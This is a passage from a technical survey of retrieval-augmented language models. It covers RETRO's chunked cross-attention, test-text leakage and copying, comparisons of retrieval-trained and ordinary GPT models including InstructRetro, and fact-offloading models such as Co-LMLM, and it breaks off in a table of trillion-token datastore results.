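Borgeaud and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy input of 12 tokens, split into three chunks of four ($C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$). Each chunk has two neighbours of five tokens each. The model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token.

| Position | Chunk | Token it predicts | Neighbours it attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $C_1$ | 2–4 | None |
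| 4 | $C_1$ | 5 | Those of $C_1$ |
| 5–7 | $C_2$ | 6–8 | Those of $C_1$ |
| 8 | $C_2$ | 9 | Those of $C_2$ |
| 9–11 | $C_3$ | 10–12 | Those of $C_2$ |
| 12 | $C_3$ | 13 | Those of $C_3$ |

The search for $C_1$'s neighbours uses tokens 1 to 4. If position 3 could attend to those neighbours, the model would have indirect information about token 4 while predicting it. Position 4 can use them because all four tokens are already known and it predicts token 5. The model therefore switches to new neighbours at the last token of a chunk rather than at the first token of the next one.

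A prediction can depend on everything retrieved so far, although each cross-attention step covers only one chunk's neighbours. For example, position 9 cross-attends only to the neighbours of $C_2$, but it also attends through self-attention to positions 4 to 7, whose vectors already contain information from the neighbours of $C_1$.

### Why is the retriever frozen?

The models train on 419 billion tokens, or about 6.6 billion chunks, and each chunk needs a search. A search of the full store takes 10 milliseconds, so running them all one after another would take about two years. Even spread over many machines, the searches would be too slow to keep up with training.

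RETRO keeps BERT frozen, so the stored and query vectors never change and a chunk always has the same neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues could therefore run all the searches over the 600-billion-token training store before training and save the results as part of the training data. REALM and Atlas can't do this, because their retrievers change during training.

The price is that RETRO's retriever never learns which text helps the language model.

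The full store has 28 billion chunks and takes 93 TB, or about 3.3 KB per chunk. Most of that is probably the chunk's vector, since 768 numbers at 32 bits take 3,072 bytes. A kNN-LM store for the same text, with a vector of 1,024 numbers for every token, would take over 7,000 TB.

### Searching during generation

When RETRO writes text, it runs a search each time it completes a chunk, encodes the neighbours it finds and uses them for the next 64 tokens. Searching adds little overhead because one search serves a whole chunk. Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt RETRO at NVIDIA with a store of 5.3 billion chunks, measured an average of 4 milliseconds per search.

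They also had to handle short prompts, which the original paper does not discuss. A 20-token prompt doesn't fill a 64-token chunk, so the model would have to generate 44 more tokens before it could retrieve anything. They therefore put padding tokens in front of the prompt to complete the first chunk, which makes neighbours available from the first generated token.

Neighbours also become outdated towards the end of a chunk. Wang and colleagues let the user choose how many tokens to generate between searches, from 1 to 64. Frequent searches suit short answers, and infrequent ones save time on long texts.

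Borgeaud and colleagues gave the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO model a prompt about beavers, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the text stayed on beavers and their lodges, while without it the text moved on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos within a few sentences. Given the opening lines of *Hamlet*, the model without retrieval invented dialogue and got stuck repeating "Approach me not". With retrieval, it continued the actual play, mostly by copying from the retrieved neighbours, which contained the scene.

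### How much does prediction improve?

The table compares RETRO with ordinary transformers trained on the same data. The sizes shown are RETRO's, and the ordinary models are slightly smaller, from 132 million to 7 billion parameters, because they lack the encoder and the cross-attention. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. The Curation Corpus pairs articles with summaries, and the score covers only the summaries.

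| Test | 172 million | 425 million | 1.5 billion | 7.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, bits per byte | 0.98 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Wikipedia, September 2021, bits per byte | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Curation Corpus, bits per byte | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 42 → 52 | 51 → 60 | 61 → 67 | 69 → 73 |

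RETRO outperformed the ordinary models at every size. On C4 the improvement was about 16% for the smallest model and 15% for the largest, and the 425-million-parameter RETRO slightly outperformed the ordinary model with 7 billion. The gain was smallest on summaries, which contain only information from the article the model has just processed. With retrieval switched off, RETRO performed about as well as the ordinary models, so training with neighbours didn't make it dependent on retrieval.

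Larger models can use more neighbours. Although training used two per chunk, the smallest model kept improving on C4 with up to about 10 neighbours and the largest with up to 40. The largest model's score (lower is better) fell only slightly, from 0.67 with 1 neighbour to 0.65 with 40, and was back at 0.67 with 100.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the improvement with a different retrieval database of 330 billion tokens. RETRO lowered perplexity on held-out text from 17.76 to 12.99 for a model with 148 million parameters, and from 10.18 to 8.10 for one with 1.5 billion. Pre-training with retrieval took about 25% more GPU hours.

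### The claim of 25 times fewer parameters

Borgeaud and colleagues report that RETRO performs comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile, a collection of text from many different sources, with 25 times fewer parameters. Jurassic-1, from AI21 Labs, has 178 billion parameters, about 24 times as many as the largest RETRO. RETRO scored better than Jurassic-1 on 10 of the 16 subsets tested, and better than the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 9.

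The table gives bits per byte for some of the subsets, with simple averages calculated from the published scores.

| Subset | Ordinary 7B model | Jurassic-1 | Gopher | RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code (GitHub) | 0.420 | 0.358 | 0.367 | 0.199 |
| Old books (Project Gutenberg) | 0.803 | 0.890 | 0.652 | 0.400 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.588 | 0.579 | 0.512 | 0.419 |
| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.688 | 0.626 |
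| Patents | 0.603 | 0.537 | 0.545 | 0.583 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.177 | 1.037 | 1.135 | 1.164 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.774 | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.670 |
| Average without code and old books | 0.797 | 0.716 | 0.720 | 0.723 |

RETRO's lead in the overall average comes entirely from program code and old books. Copies are easiest to find in these subsets, since programmers reuse code and out-of-copyright books exist in many editions. On the other 14 subsets, the three models perform about equally, even though RETRO is much smaller than the other two. On mathematics problems, RETRO barely improved on the ordinary model, probably because similar-looking problems have different answers.

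The comparison with Jurassic-1 counts only parameters and leaves out RETRO's retrieval store, which is over 250 times as large as Jurassic-1's weights (about 0.36 TB at 16 bits per number). RETRO saves computation because it runs a much smaller network for every token. The models also trained on different data. Borgeaud and colleagues note that theirs included many books, which probably explains why even their 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval beat Jurassic-1 on the book subsets.

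### Copies of the test text

RETRO can look up its training data during a test. If that data contains part of the test text, the model can copy that part. To see how much this matters, Borgeaud and colleagues trained a small transformer on WikiText-103, added retrieval to it, and then varied only the database it retrieved from.

| Store | Tokens (billions) | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
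| Wikipedia | 4 | 18.97 |
| 1% of the full store | 18 | 20.33 |
| 10% of the full store | 179 | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 | 10.23 |
| Full store | 1,792 | 3.92 |

With Wikipedia as the store, RETRO did slightly better than kNN-LM, which had a perplexity of 19.54. RETRO's perplexity fell to 3.92 with the full store. A model of this size could predict encyclopedia articles that well only by retrieving parts of those same articles.

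Some of the test text had leaked into the store. The researchers had taken the test articles out of their Wikipedia data and removed every document whose similarity to a test document was 0.8 or higher. They measured similarity as the number of 13-token sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. But a web page that contains a complete test article plus an equal amount of other text scores only 0.5, so it stays in. For the WikiText-103 article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe, RETRO's neighbours contained nearly all of the second and third chunks word for word.

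The effect of store size on C4 looks suspicious for the same reason. The largest model scored 0.78 without retrieval, 0.75 with a store of 180 billion tokens, 0.71 with 900 billion and 0.66 with the full store, so the last doubling gave almost half of the total gain. If the store mainly supplied general knowledge, one would expect diminishing returns. A steady gain is more typical of finding particular matching texts, because half of a store contains only about half of them.

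### Leaving out the overlapping chunks

Borgeaud and colleagues developed a measure to separate copying from other gains. For each test chunk $C$, they find the ten nearest neighbours in the training data and the longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with any of them. Dividing its length by the chunk's length gives the overlap $r(C)$, from 0 to 1. They then compute bits per byte only on chunks with an overlap of at most $\alpha$:

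$$\text{bpb}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}-\log_2 p(C)}{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}\text{bytes}(C)}.$$

An invented example with three chunks of 256 bytes each shows why this is useful:

| Chunk | Longest shared run | $r(C)$ | Bits, ordinary model | Bits, RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 tokens | 0.06 | 256 | 246 |
| B | 20 tokens | 0.31 | 240 | 200 |
| C | 64 tokens | 1.00 | 230 | 40 |

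Over all three chunks, the ordinary model scores 0.95 and RETRO scores 0.63. With $\alpha=0.125$, only chunk A remains, and the ordinary model scores 1.00 and RETRO 0.96. Most of RETRO's apparent advantage came from one copied chunk, but a small advantage remains without it.

The real results on C4 and WikiText-103 had the same pattern. RETRO's advantage grew with the overlap, so it exploits leaked text more than an ordinary model does. But it also beat the ordinary model at $\alpha=0.125$, where no chunk shares a run of more than eight tokens with its neighbours. The RETRO paper concludes that only a modest fraction of the gains comes from leakage, and that RETRO can generalise using both its weights and the retrieved text.

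A separate check used 23 Wikipedia articles from September 2021 that were new or heavily edited after data collection ended and have almost no overlap with the store. RETRO's improvement on them was 6 to 7%, less than half its improvement on C4. By interpolation, this is equivalent to making an ordinary model roughly two to four times as large, compared with RETRO's headline figure of ten times. The sample is small, but this is probably the best estimate of what the store adds for text that is really new.

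### Which tokens become easier to predict?

A chunk with no shared run longer than eight tokens can still share many shorter runs, so Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) looked at individual tokens in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt the 425-million-parameter RETRO with a public dataset of 52 billion tokens and sorted each test token by the length of the matching run that ends at it.

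Suppose a neighbour contains "Publishers Weekly wrote" and the test text is "In its starred review, Publishers Weekly wrote". If we count words as tokens, "Publishers" has an overlap of 1, "Weekly" has 2 and "wrote" has 3. The word "starred" has an overlap of 0 if neither neighbour contains it.

Retrieval lowered the average loss (the negative log-probability) by 11%, but the reduction was 42% for program code and only 3% for Wikipedia. Almost all of the average reduction came from tokens that also occurred in the neighbours. When the overlap reached five tokens, the loss was only 6% of the loss for tokens with no overlap. For tokens with no overlap, retrieval sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, with a slightly negative net effect. Norlund and colleagues conclude that RETRO's gains come "almost exclusively" from copying, and that even a short overlap can lower the loss a lot, so gains within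 the eight-token limit don't prove generalisation.

This is strong evidence about where the gains are, but copying a token can take more understanding than the word "copying" suggests. In one example from Borgeaud and colleagues, an article on the 2021 final of an Irish football championship says that "Ulster champions Tyrone" won. A neighbour about the 2018 final mentions Tyrone, but in a different sentence. To raise the probability of "Tyrone" after "Ulster champions", the model has to pick the right name out of 256 tokens, most of which don't fit. Extractive readers also copy their answers, and people don't generally conclude from this that they understand nothing.

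The sorting also makes the result for non-overlapping tokens look worse. When the text follows a neighbour for several tokens and then departs from it, the model has put too much probability on the neighbour's next token. The real next token often doesn't occur in the neighbours, so this loss is counted in the non-overlapping group, where it could hide gains on other tokens.

Norlund and colleagues used a store about 2.5% the size of the original, and with a larger store or model, RETRO might gain more from retrieved text that doesn't match. Their baseline was RETRO with its cross-attention removed rather than a model trained without retrieval, but the original results suggest that this choice makes little difference.

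### Would keyword search find better neighbours?

If shared tokens matter so much, a retriever that looks for them should help. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) first found that how much retrieval helps with a given chunk correlates more strongly with the number of shared tokens (0.49) than with the closeness of the vectors (0.33).

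They then took a trained RETRO of about 630 million parameters and changed only the way it finds neighbours at test time:

| Neighbours | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.00 |
| Dense retrieval | 10.87 |
| Dense retrieval, top 1,000 reranked by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

BM25 lowered perplexity by another 18% relative to dense retrieval, even though the model had trained with densely retrieved neighbours. Reranking the dense retriever's results achieved only about a fifth of this, because they lacked most of the best matches. Only 22% of BM25's top four neighbours were among the dense retriever's top 1,000. But BM25 takes a lot of computation on a large store, and Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured only perplexity, so the gain may come only from better copying.

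Overlap also determines whether the model learns to use its neighbours. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, added RETRO's layers to a trained 345-million-parameter GPT model. During training, they limited how many tokens a neighbour could share with its chunk. Every model had ordinary neighbours at test time. With limits of up to about 32 tokens, the models never learned to benefit from neighbours, and perplexity stayed around 10. With higher limits, perplexity fell to about 5.6, and more overlap made learning faster.

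A model apparently needs some easy cases where copying works before it learns to use its retrieved neighbours. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann created such cases by replacing one of the four retrieved chunks with a paraphrase of the input chunk. Training then reached its lowest perplexity with about 40% less data, although that perplexity was slightly worse, at 6.1. For models that already had high overlap, the paraphrases added few shared tokens but still sped up learning, so the number of shared tokens doesn't fully explain the improvement.

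### What remains of the claim to generalisation?

RETRO predicts new text better with a retrieval database than without one, as tests on Wikipedia articles from September 2021 show. Most of the gain comes from finding a useful word or phrase in a related document and reusing it. The evidence doesn't show that RETRO often uses retrieved text to predict words missing from that text. Copying is valuable for names, dates and code, but perplexity improves just as much when a correct word is copied as when it is inferred, so it is a poor measure of whether the model can reason with what it retrieves.

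RETRO may copy partly because its training data contains near-copies, which make copying useful. Norlund and colleagues suggested training with neighbours that have the same meaning but different words. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, did something similar with small models that fill in masked words. They paired each Wikipedia text with a paraphrase, written by a language model to share little of the original wording, and the models learned to rely on the paraphrases for facts. With the paraphrases removed after training, a 98-million-parameter model scored 41.5 on a set of facts from Wikipedia, compared with 53.6 for one trained without them, but it did slightly better on most measures of grammar.

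So a model can learn to take facts from text that is worded differently. But the paraphrases kept many of the names, which are often the answers to factual questions. Every text also came with a perfect match, which a real retriever can't always provide. When Samuel and colleagues replaced half of the paraphrases with random text, the models went back to storing more facts in their weights.

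## Does pre-training with retrieval beat adding it later?

RETRO used retrieved text throughout its pre-training, which required billions of searches before training could start. Two alternatives take less computation. A developer can add retrieval layers to a finished language model and train it a little longer, or leave pre-training alone and supply passages only during fine-tuning or in the prompt.

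A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same text, one with retrieval and one without, and then give both the same passages in the same way. Most published comparisons don't meet at least one of these conditions.

### Converting a trained model

Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to their own ordinary transformers after pre-training. They froze the existing weights, inserted a neighbour encoder and chunked cross-attention layers with random starting weights, and trained only these new parts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the new weights were less than 10% of the total. Training used 6 million sequences, or about 12 billion tokens, which is 3% of what pre-training had used.

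The converted models quickly outperformed the originals on language-modelling tests and came close to RETRO models trained from scratch. Because the original weights had not changed, switching retrieval off restored the original model exactly.

So most of RETRO's improvement in prediction doesn't depend on training with retrieval from the start. This fits the evidence that the improvement comes largely from copying, which a few new layers may be able to learn quickly.

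### RETRO as a question-answering system

Borgeaud and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7.5-billion-parameter RETRO on Natural Questions, supplying 20 DPR passages per question through cross-attention. They padded each input so that the label "answer:" fell at the end of the first 64-token chunk, the first position with access to retrieved text.

RETRO scored 45.5 exact match (EM), compared with 30.4 for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model without passages, so retrieval helped. But Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD) had scored 51.4 with a reader about a tenth of RETRO's size and no pre-training with retrieval. FiD used 100 passages per question, but RETRO stopped improving at 20, so more passages would not have helped it.

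The suggested explanation is that RETRO's decoder relies too little on the retrieved passages. FiD is built on T5, which is pre-trained to fill gaps in text that only its encoder processes, so its decoder can do little without the encoder's output. RETRO's decoder processes all the preceding text itself and can predict most tokens well enough without the retrieved passages.

### Two models trained alike

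Perplexity had been the main evidence for RETRO, so Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether the gains carried over to writing and other tasks. They trained GPT and RETRO models on the same 330 billion tokens, with the same decoder design, settings and number of steps. The retrieval database held only the training text, so neither model had access to extra information. RETRO's extra layers made its models 14 to 17% larger than the GPT models.

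Each table cell gives GPT's result, then RETRO's. The sizes are RETRO's. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short text, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions. The models were not trained on the tasks, except in the last row.

| Test | 148 million | 410 million | 1.5 billion | 9.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 31.3 → 36.2 | 43.2 → 46.2 | 56.7 → 59.0 | 72.3 → 70.6 |
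| BoolQ | 59.3 → 61.8 | 57.4 → 57.2 | 62.2 → 62.7 | 67.3 → 70.7 |
| Average of nine tasks | 46.7 → 47.4 | 50.0 → 50.4 | 54.3 → 55.0 | 60.0 → 60.5 |
| HellaSwag after fine-tuning | 35.4 → 40.8 | 52.7 → 55.1 | 67.7 → 68.5 | 75.3 → 74.5 |

Retrieval improves task scores much less than it improves perplexity. The 410-million-parameter RETRO had a perplexity of 10.06, slightly better than the 10.18 of a GPT with 1.3 billion parameters, about three times as many. But retrieval raised RETRO's average on the nine tasks by only about half a point, to 50.4, while the larger GPT averaged 54.3.

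Even that half point is doubtful for the largest model. At that size, RETRO did worse than GPT on five of the nine tasks. Its average was higher only because of a 5.7-point gain on HANS, a test of logical inference on which GPT scored about 50% at every size, no better than guessing. RETRO's advantage on HellaSwag also shrank as the models grew and then reversed, with or without fine-tuning.

RETRO's writing was less repetitive and slightly more factual than GPT's. Averaged over the four model sizes, about a fifth fewer of RETRO's texts ended in a repeated phrase, although this was rare for both designs (1.1% of texts for the largest RETRO and 1.4% for the largest GPT). When the 1.5-billion-parameter models always chose the most probable next token, 37.4% of the names in RETRO's output were missing from the reference documents, compared with 39.9% for GPT. The documents supported 16.7% of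 RETRO's output and 12.9% of GPT's. These differences nearly disappeared when the models sampled tokens at random instead. Human raters found the two largest models about equally fluent and relevant.

The store also affected how toxic RETRO's output was. GPT produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 37% of prompts. RETRO did so for 40% of prompts when it retrieved from the training text and 35% when it retrieved from Wikipedia.

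### What if plain GPT gets the same neighbours?

Wang and colleagues then put RETRO's best neighbour in front of GPT's input on HellaSwag, without fine-tuning. The largest GPT's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 24.1%, which is no better than guessing, and the smaller models fell to the same level. The researchers suspect that the neighbours were noisy and that GPT relied too heavily on them. RETRO had learned during pre-training when to ignore such text.

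This is a real advantage, but it is weak evidence about prompting in general. BERT had found these neighbours in a mixed web corpus, and HellaSwag questions rarely need a document. Ram and colleagues had more than doubled a frozen LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions by giving it DPR passages for questions that did need them. The drop to chance at every model size also suggests that the inserted text disrupted the format of the task rather than only misleading the model.

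### RETRO++

For question answering, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the models and made a variant of RETRO called RETRO++. It puts the best passage in the decoder's input, as ordinary text before the question, and sends the other passages through the encoder and cross-attention. The table gives EM for the largest models.

| Model | Passages in the decoder's input | Passages through cross-attention | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
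|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | None | None | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO | None | All | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT | Best one | None | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO++ | Best one | The rest | 54.1 | 66.7 |

Moving one passage into the decoder's input raised RETRO's score on Natural Questions by 13.2 points. A GPT pre-trained without retrieval and given only one passage scored ten points higher than RETRO with all the passages. On this dataset, it mattered more where the text entered the network than whether pre-training had included retrieval.

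RETRO++ beat GPT by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 5.8 on TriviaQA, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to pre-training with retrieval. But RETRO++ also had more passages than GPT, which can matter a lot, as one of their examples shows. Asked who invented the first home video security system, GPT answered "sanders associates", a company described in the first passage as the birthplace of the home video *game* console. RETRO++ correctly answered "marie van brittan brown", whose biography was the third passage, which GPT didn't have. A fairer test would have given GPT the other passages too.

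### InstructRetro

The NVIDIA group then combined conversion with a much better control. In *InstructRetro*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) took a GPT with 43 billion parameters, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and trained two copies of it on the same further 100 billion tokens. One copy remained an ordinary GPT, while the other gained RETRO's encoder and cross-attention, which brought it to 48 billion parameters, and retrieved from a store of 1.2 trillion tokens.

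Unlike Borgeaud and colleagues, they trained the original weights as well as the new ones. In a trial with an 823-million-parameter model, this gave faster learning and lower perplexity than freezing the original weights. But it also means switching retrieval off no longer restores the original model.

RETRO's perplexity was about as good as that of a GPT four times its size, and its advantage over GPT did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters. The whole process took only 2.58% more GPU hours than training GPT on all 1.2 trillion tokens, because retrieval was used for only a twelfth of the tokens. If GPU hours are proportional to tokens, the final phase, which used retrieval, took roughly 30% more GPU hours than it would have without it.

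The group then instruction-tuned both models, which means fine-tuning them on examples of instructions and good responses. These examples had no useful neighbours, so the group disconnected RETRO's encoder and trained only the decoder. In the tests, both models had the relevant text in their prompts. The group ran RETRO once with its encoder connected, so that the encoder also processed the top two passages, and once with the encoder removed. The F1 scores in the table give partial credit for answers that share words with the accepted one.

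| Test | GPT, 43 billion | RETRO without its encoder, 43 billion | RETRO with its encoder, 48 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, EM | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA, EM | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA, F1 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| NarrativeQA, F1 | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP, F1 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

Removing the encoder made almost no difference, and most scores were slightly higher without it. The remaining decoder had the same design and size as GPT but still did better than GPT on every test. The benefit of training with retrieval must therefore have been in the decoder's weights.

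The decoder gained 3 to 6 points on the four tests where the text came with the question, but only 1.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA, where a retriever had to find the passages. So training with retrieval probably made it better at using text it is given. Wang and colleagues propose much the same explanation.

They also report an average relative improvement of 16% on three summarisation datasets, but most of this comes from government reports, where the score rose from 12.6 to 17.5. On the other two datasets it rose by about half a point.

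The result shows that a model can benefit from training with retrieval and then be used as an ordinary GPT with passages in its prompt. It doesn't prove that a retrieval encoder is useless, because this one had no instruction tuning and the decoder had learned to follow instructions without the encoder.

### Why does GPT win after tuning?

Another NVIDIA study, *GPT vs RETRO* (Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev, 2024), seems to point the other way. It tested base models from the InstructRetro project on six datasets: four of question answering, one of multiple-choice questions and one of meeting summaries. Each model received five passages, GPT in its prompt and RETRO only through cross-attention.

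They tested the models first without training on the tasks and then with parameter-efficient tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and freezes the rest. One such method, LoRA, adds a product of two small matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. For the largest GPT, LoRA trains 50 million weights instead of 43 billion. The table gives average scores and GPT's sizes.

| Size | GPT, untuned | RETRO, untuned | GPT, LoRA | RETRO, LoRA |
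|---|---|---|---|---|
| 823 million | 6.5 | 8.6 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| 2.25 billion | 12.2 | 14.5 | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| 8.5 billion | 17.6 | 17.0 | 40.9 | 34.2 |
| 22 billion | 17.7 | 20.2 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 43 billion | 17.7 | 21.8 | 43.7 | 37.4 |

Before tuning, RETRO outscored GPT at four of the five model sizes. After tuning, GPT was ahead by 5 to 7 points at every size. RETRO still trailed after full fine-tuning, which was tried at two sizes. At 8.5 billion parameters, GPT scored 42.0 and RETRO 31.7.

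The untuned scores partly measure whether a model answers in the expected format. In one example, the smallest RETRO found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format. Both designs also scored close to zero on the multiple-choice questions. Tuning removes most of this problem, so the tuned scores better show how well each design can use passages.

Ficek and colleagues suggest that GPT improves more because its pre-training did not focus on retrieval, which leaves more room for improvement. That could explain why GPT catches up with RETRO, but not why it ends up well ahead. How the passages reach the decoder is a better explanation. In the InstructRetro tests, both decoders had the text in their prompts, and the one trained with retrieval did better. In Ficek and colleagues' study, RETRO received the passages only through cross-attention, and it did worse than GPT. RETRO had also done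 worse than GPT with one passage in its input, before RETRO++ moved that passage into the decoder's input. Tuning RETRO's decoder with the passages in its prompt would settle the question, but the study did not test this.

The next table sets out which conditions each comparison kept equal.

| Comparison | Model size | Training text | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO and FiD | RETRO ten times as large | Different | Different number and route |
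| RETRO and GPT on nine tasks | RETRO 14–17% larger | Same | RETRO only |
| RETRO++ and GPT with one passage | RETRO++ 14% larger | Same | RETRO++ has more |
| InstructRetro without its encoder, and GPT | Same | Same | Same, in the prompt |
| RETRO and GPT with LoRA | RETRO 7–12% larger | Same | Same number, different route |

Only the InstructRetro comparison isolates the effect of pre-training with retrieval, and it favours retrieval by a modest margin. It compares a single pair of models, so some of the difference could be chance, but the retrieval model led on every test, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. It also tests retrieval only in the last twelfth of training. In Atlas's pre-training ablation, most of the benefit likewise came from a reader that had learned to use passages, and the benefit was much larger because the model had few examples to learn from.

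### Teaching a model to leave facts out

All the models above are trained to predict the facts in their training text, so their weights hold many of those facts even when a retrieval store is available. Work from 2025 and 2026 changes the training objective to discourage this. Adding retrieval to an ordinary model later can't easily achieve the same result, because the model has already memorised the facts.

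Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, added lookups to about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Before a sentence gives Napoleon's date of birth, for example, the training text contains a query for the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "birth date", followed by the value. If $M$ is the set of positions that hold looked-up values, the loss is

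$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\notin M}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

The model is trained to write a database query and to continue the text once the value is returned, but not to predict the value itself. GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from those annotations and labeled the rest, producing a database of 54.6 million facts. When generating text, the model writes a query whenever a fact is needed, and the system inserts the closest match from the database.

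The 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9 on FactScore, which measures the share of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 14.0. On T-REx, which tests whether a model can complete a factual sentence, the first model scored 58.1 and the ordinary model scored 52.0.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their method with adding retrieval later, using GPT-2 models of 355 million parameters. Their model scored 23.9 on FactScore and 58.7 on T-REx, while putting retrieved Wikipedia text in the prompt gave 20.1 and 75.8. Prompting scored much higher on T-REx even though this baseline is less well matched. Its scores without retrieval are those of OpenAI's released GPT-2, not of the GPT-2 they had trained on Wikipedia.

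Written queries are restrictive because every fact must fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its model produces a marker token when it needs a fact, and the model's internal vector at that token serves as the query. The store holds short stretches of text of any kind, each with its own vector. Alongside the loss above, the model trains on a contrastive loss much like DPR's, which brings each query vector close to the vector of a question that the fact answers. Forming a query this way took 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version that writes out a question, and gave better answers.

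The models had 360 million parameters, were trained on 90 billion tokens of web text plus Wikipedia, and used a store of 240 million facts from Wikipedia. Retrieval in the prompt used the top four BM25 passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions, each with a single answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
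| Ordinary model, passages in the prompt | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, passages in the prompt as well | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM beat the ordinary model on all four tests, but when the ordinary model was given retrieved passages in its prompt, each model won two. Co-LMLM did far better on PopQA's obscure entities. The model with passages did better on TriviaQA and T-REx, even though its retriever was simple and it had not been trained to use the text. A better retriever or a newer copy of Wikipedia might narrow the gap on the two tests it lost.

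Feldman and colleagues also note that Co-LMLM scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is meant to test what a model knows without searching, so this comparison mainly shows the value of having a store to retrieve from.

Leaving facts out did little harm to other abilities. On five tests of general language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 and the ordinary model 55.0. When both were trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored slightly lower, at 40.6 compared with 41.8.

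The clearest advantage over adding retrieval later is that deleting an entry can remove a fact from the whole system. Both papers tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After the entries for 5% of the questions were deleted, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's performance on those questions from that of a model that had never trained on them. Its other answers didn't get worse. An ordinary model with passages in its prompt may still have the deleted fact in its weights. But the separation between the weights and the store isn't complete, since Co-LMLM still completed a third of the T-REx sentences correctly with its store switched off.

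Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes come from the search. It got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these, never searched for the right fact in 12, and had the answer but failed to use it in one. Forcing a search before every answer raised its TriviaQA score from 36.9 to 43.3, slightly above the ordinary model's score with passages.

The small size of these models also favours the method. *KARLA* (2026), which trains models to answer from a knowledge base the user already has, cites an estimate that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 360 million parameters can hold 90 MB, or three bits for each of the 240 million facts in Co-LMLM's store. A model a hundred times larger could memorise many more of these facts, so it would probably gain less from looking them up. Neither paper reports training a model with more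 than 400 million parameters from scratch in this way.

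## How much training data or model size can a text store replace?

Co-LMLM moves facts from the model's weights into a store. Feldman and colleagues report that their 360-million-parameter version has lower perplexity than a released model of the same design trained on 40 times as much text. But their main test articles came from Simple English Wikipedia, and the store covers most of the facts in them, so the comparison favours Co-LMLM.

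More generally, a developer with a fixed body of text can train a model on it, keep it for lookup, or do both. If the model has $N$ parameters and is trained on $D$ tokens, and the store holds $R$ tokens, how far can a larger $R$ make up for a smaller $D$ or $N$?

### A store of 1.4 trillion tokens

Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built an open text store called MassiveDS for *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. Over 80% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and code. They added the three best passages, each up to 256 words long, to the prompts of existing models.

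Building a separate index for every store size would have taken too much computation, so they searched the full store once and kept the top 1,000 passages for each question. To imitate a store a tenth of the size, they retained each of these passages with probability 0.1 and used the three highest-ranked passages that remained. This gives the same result as searching a random tenth of the store, unless fewer than three passages remain. Even at the smallest size, 1% of the store, at least three remain 99.7% of the time.

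The table gives results for Llama-2 7B. MedQA consists of medical exam questions.

| Test | No store | 2018 Wikipedia | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
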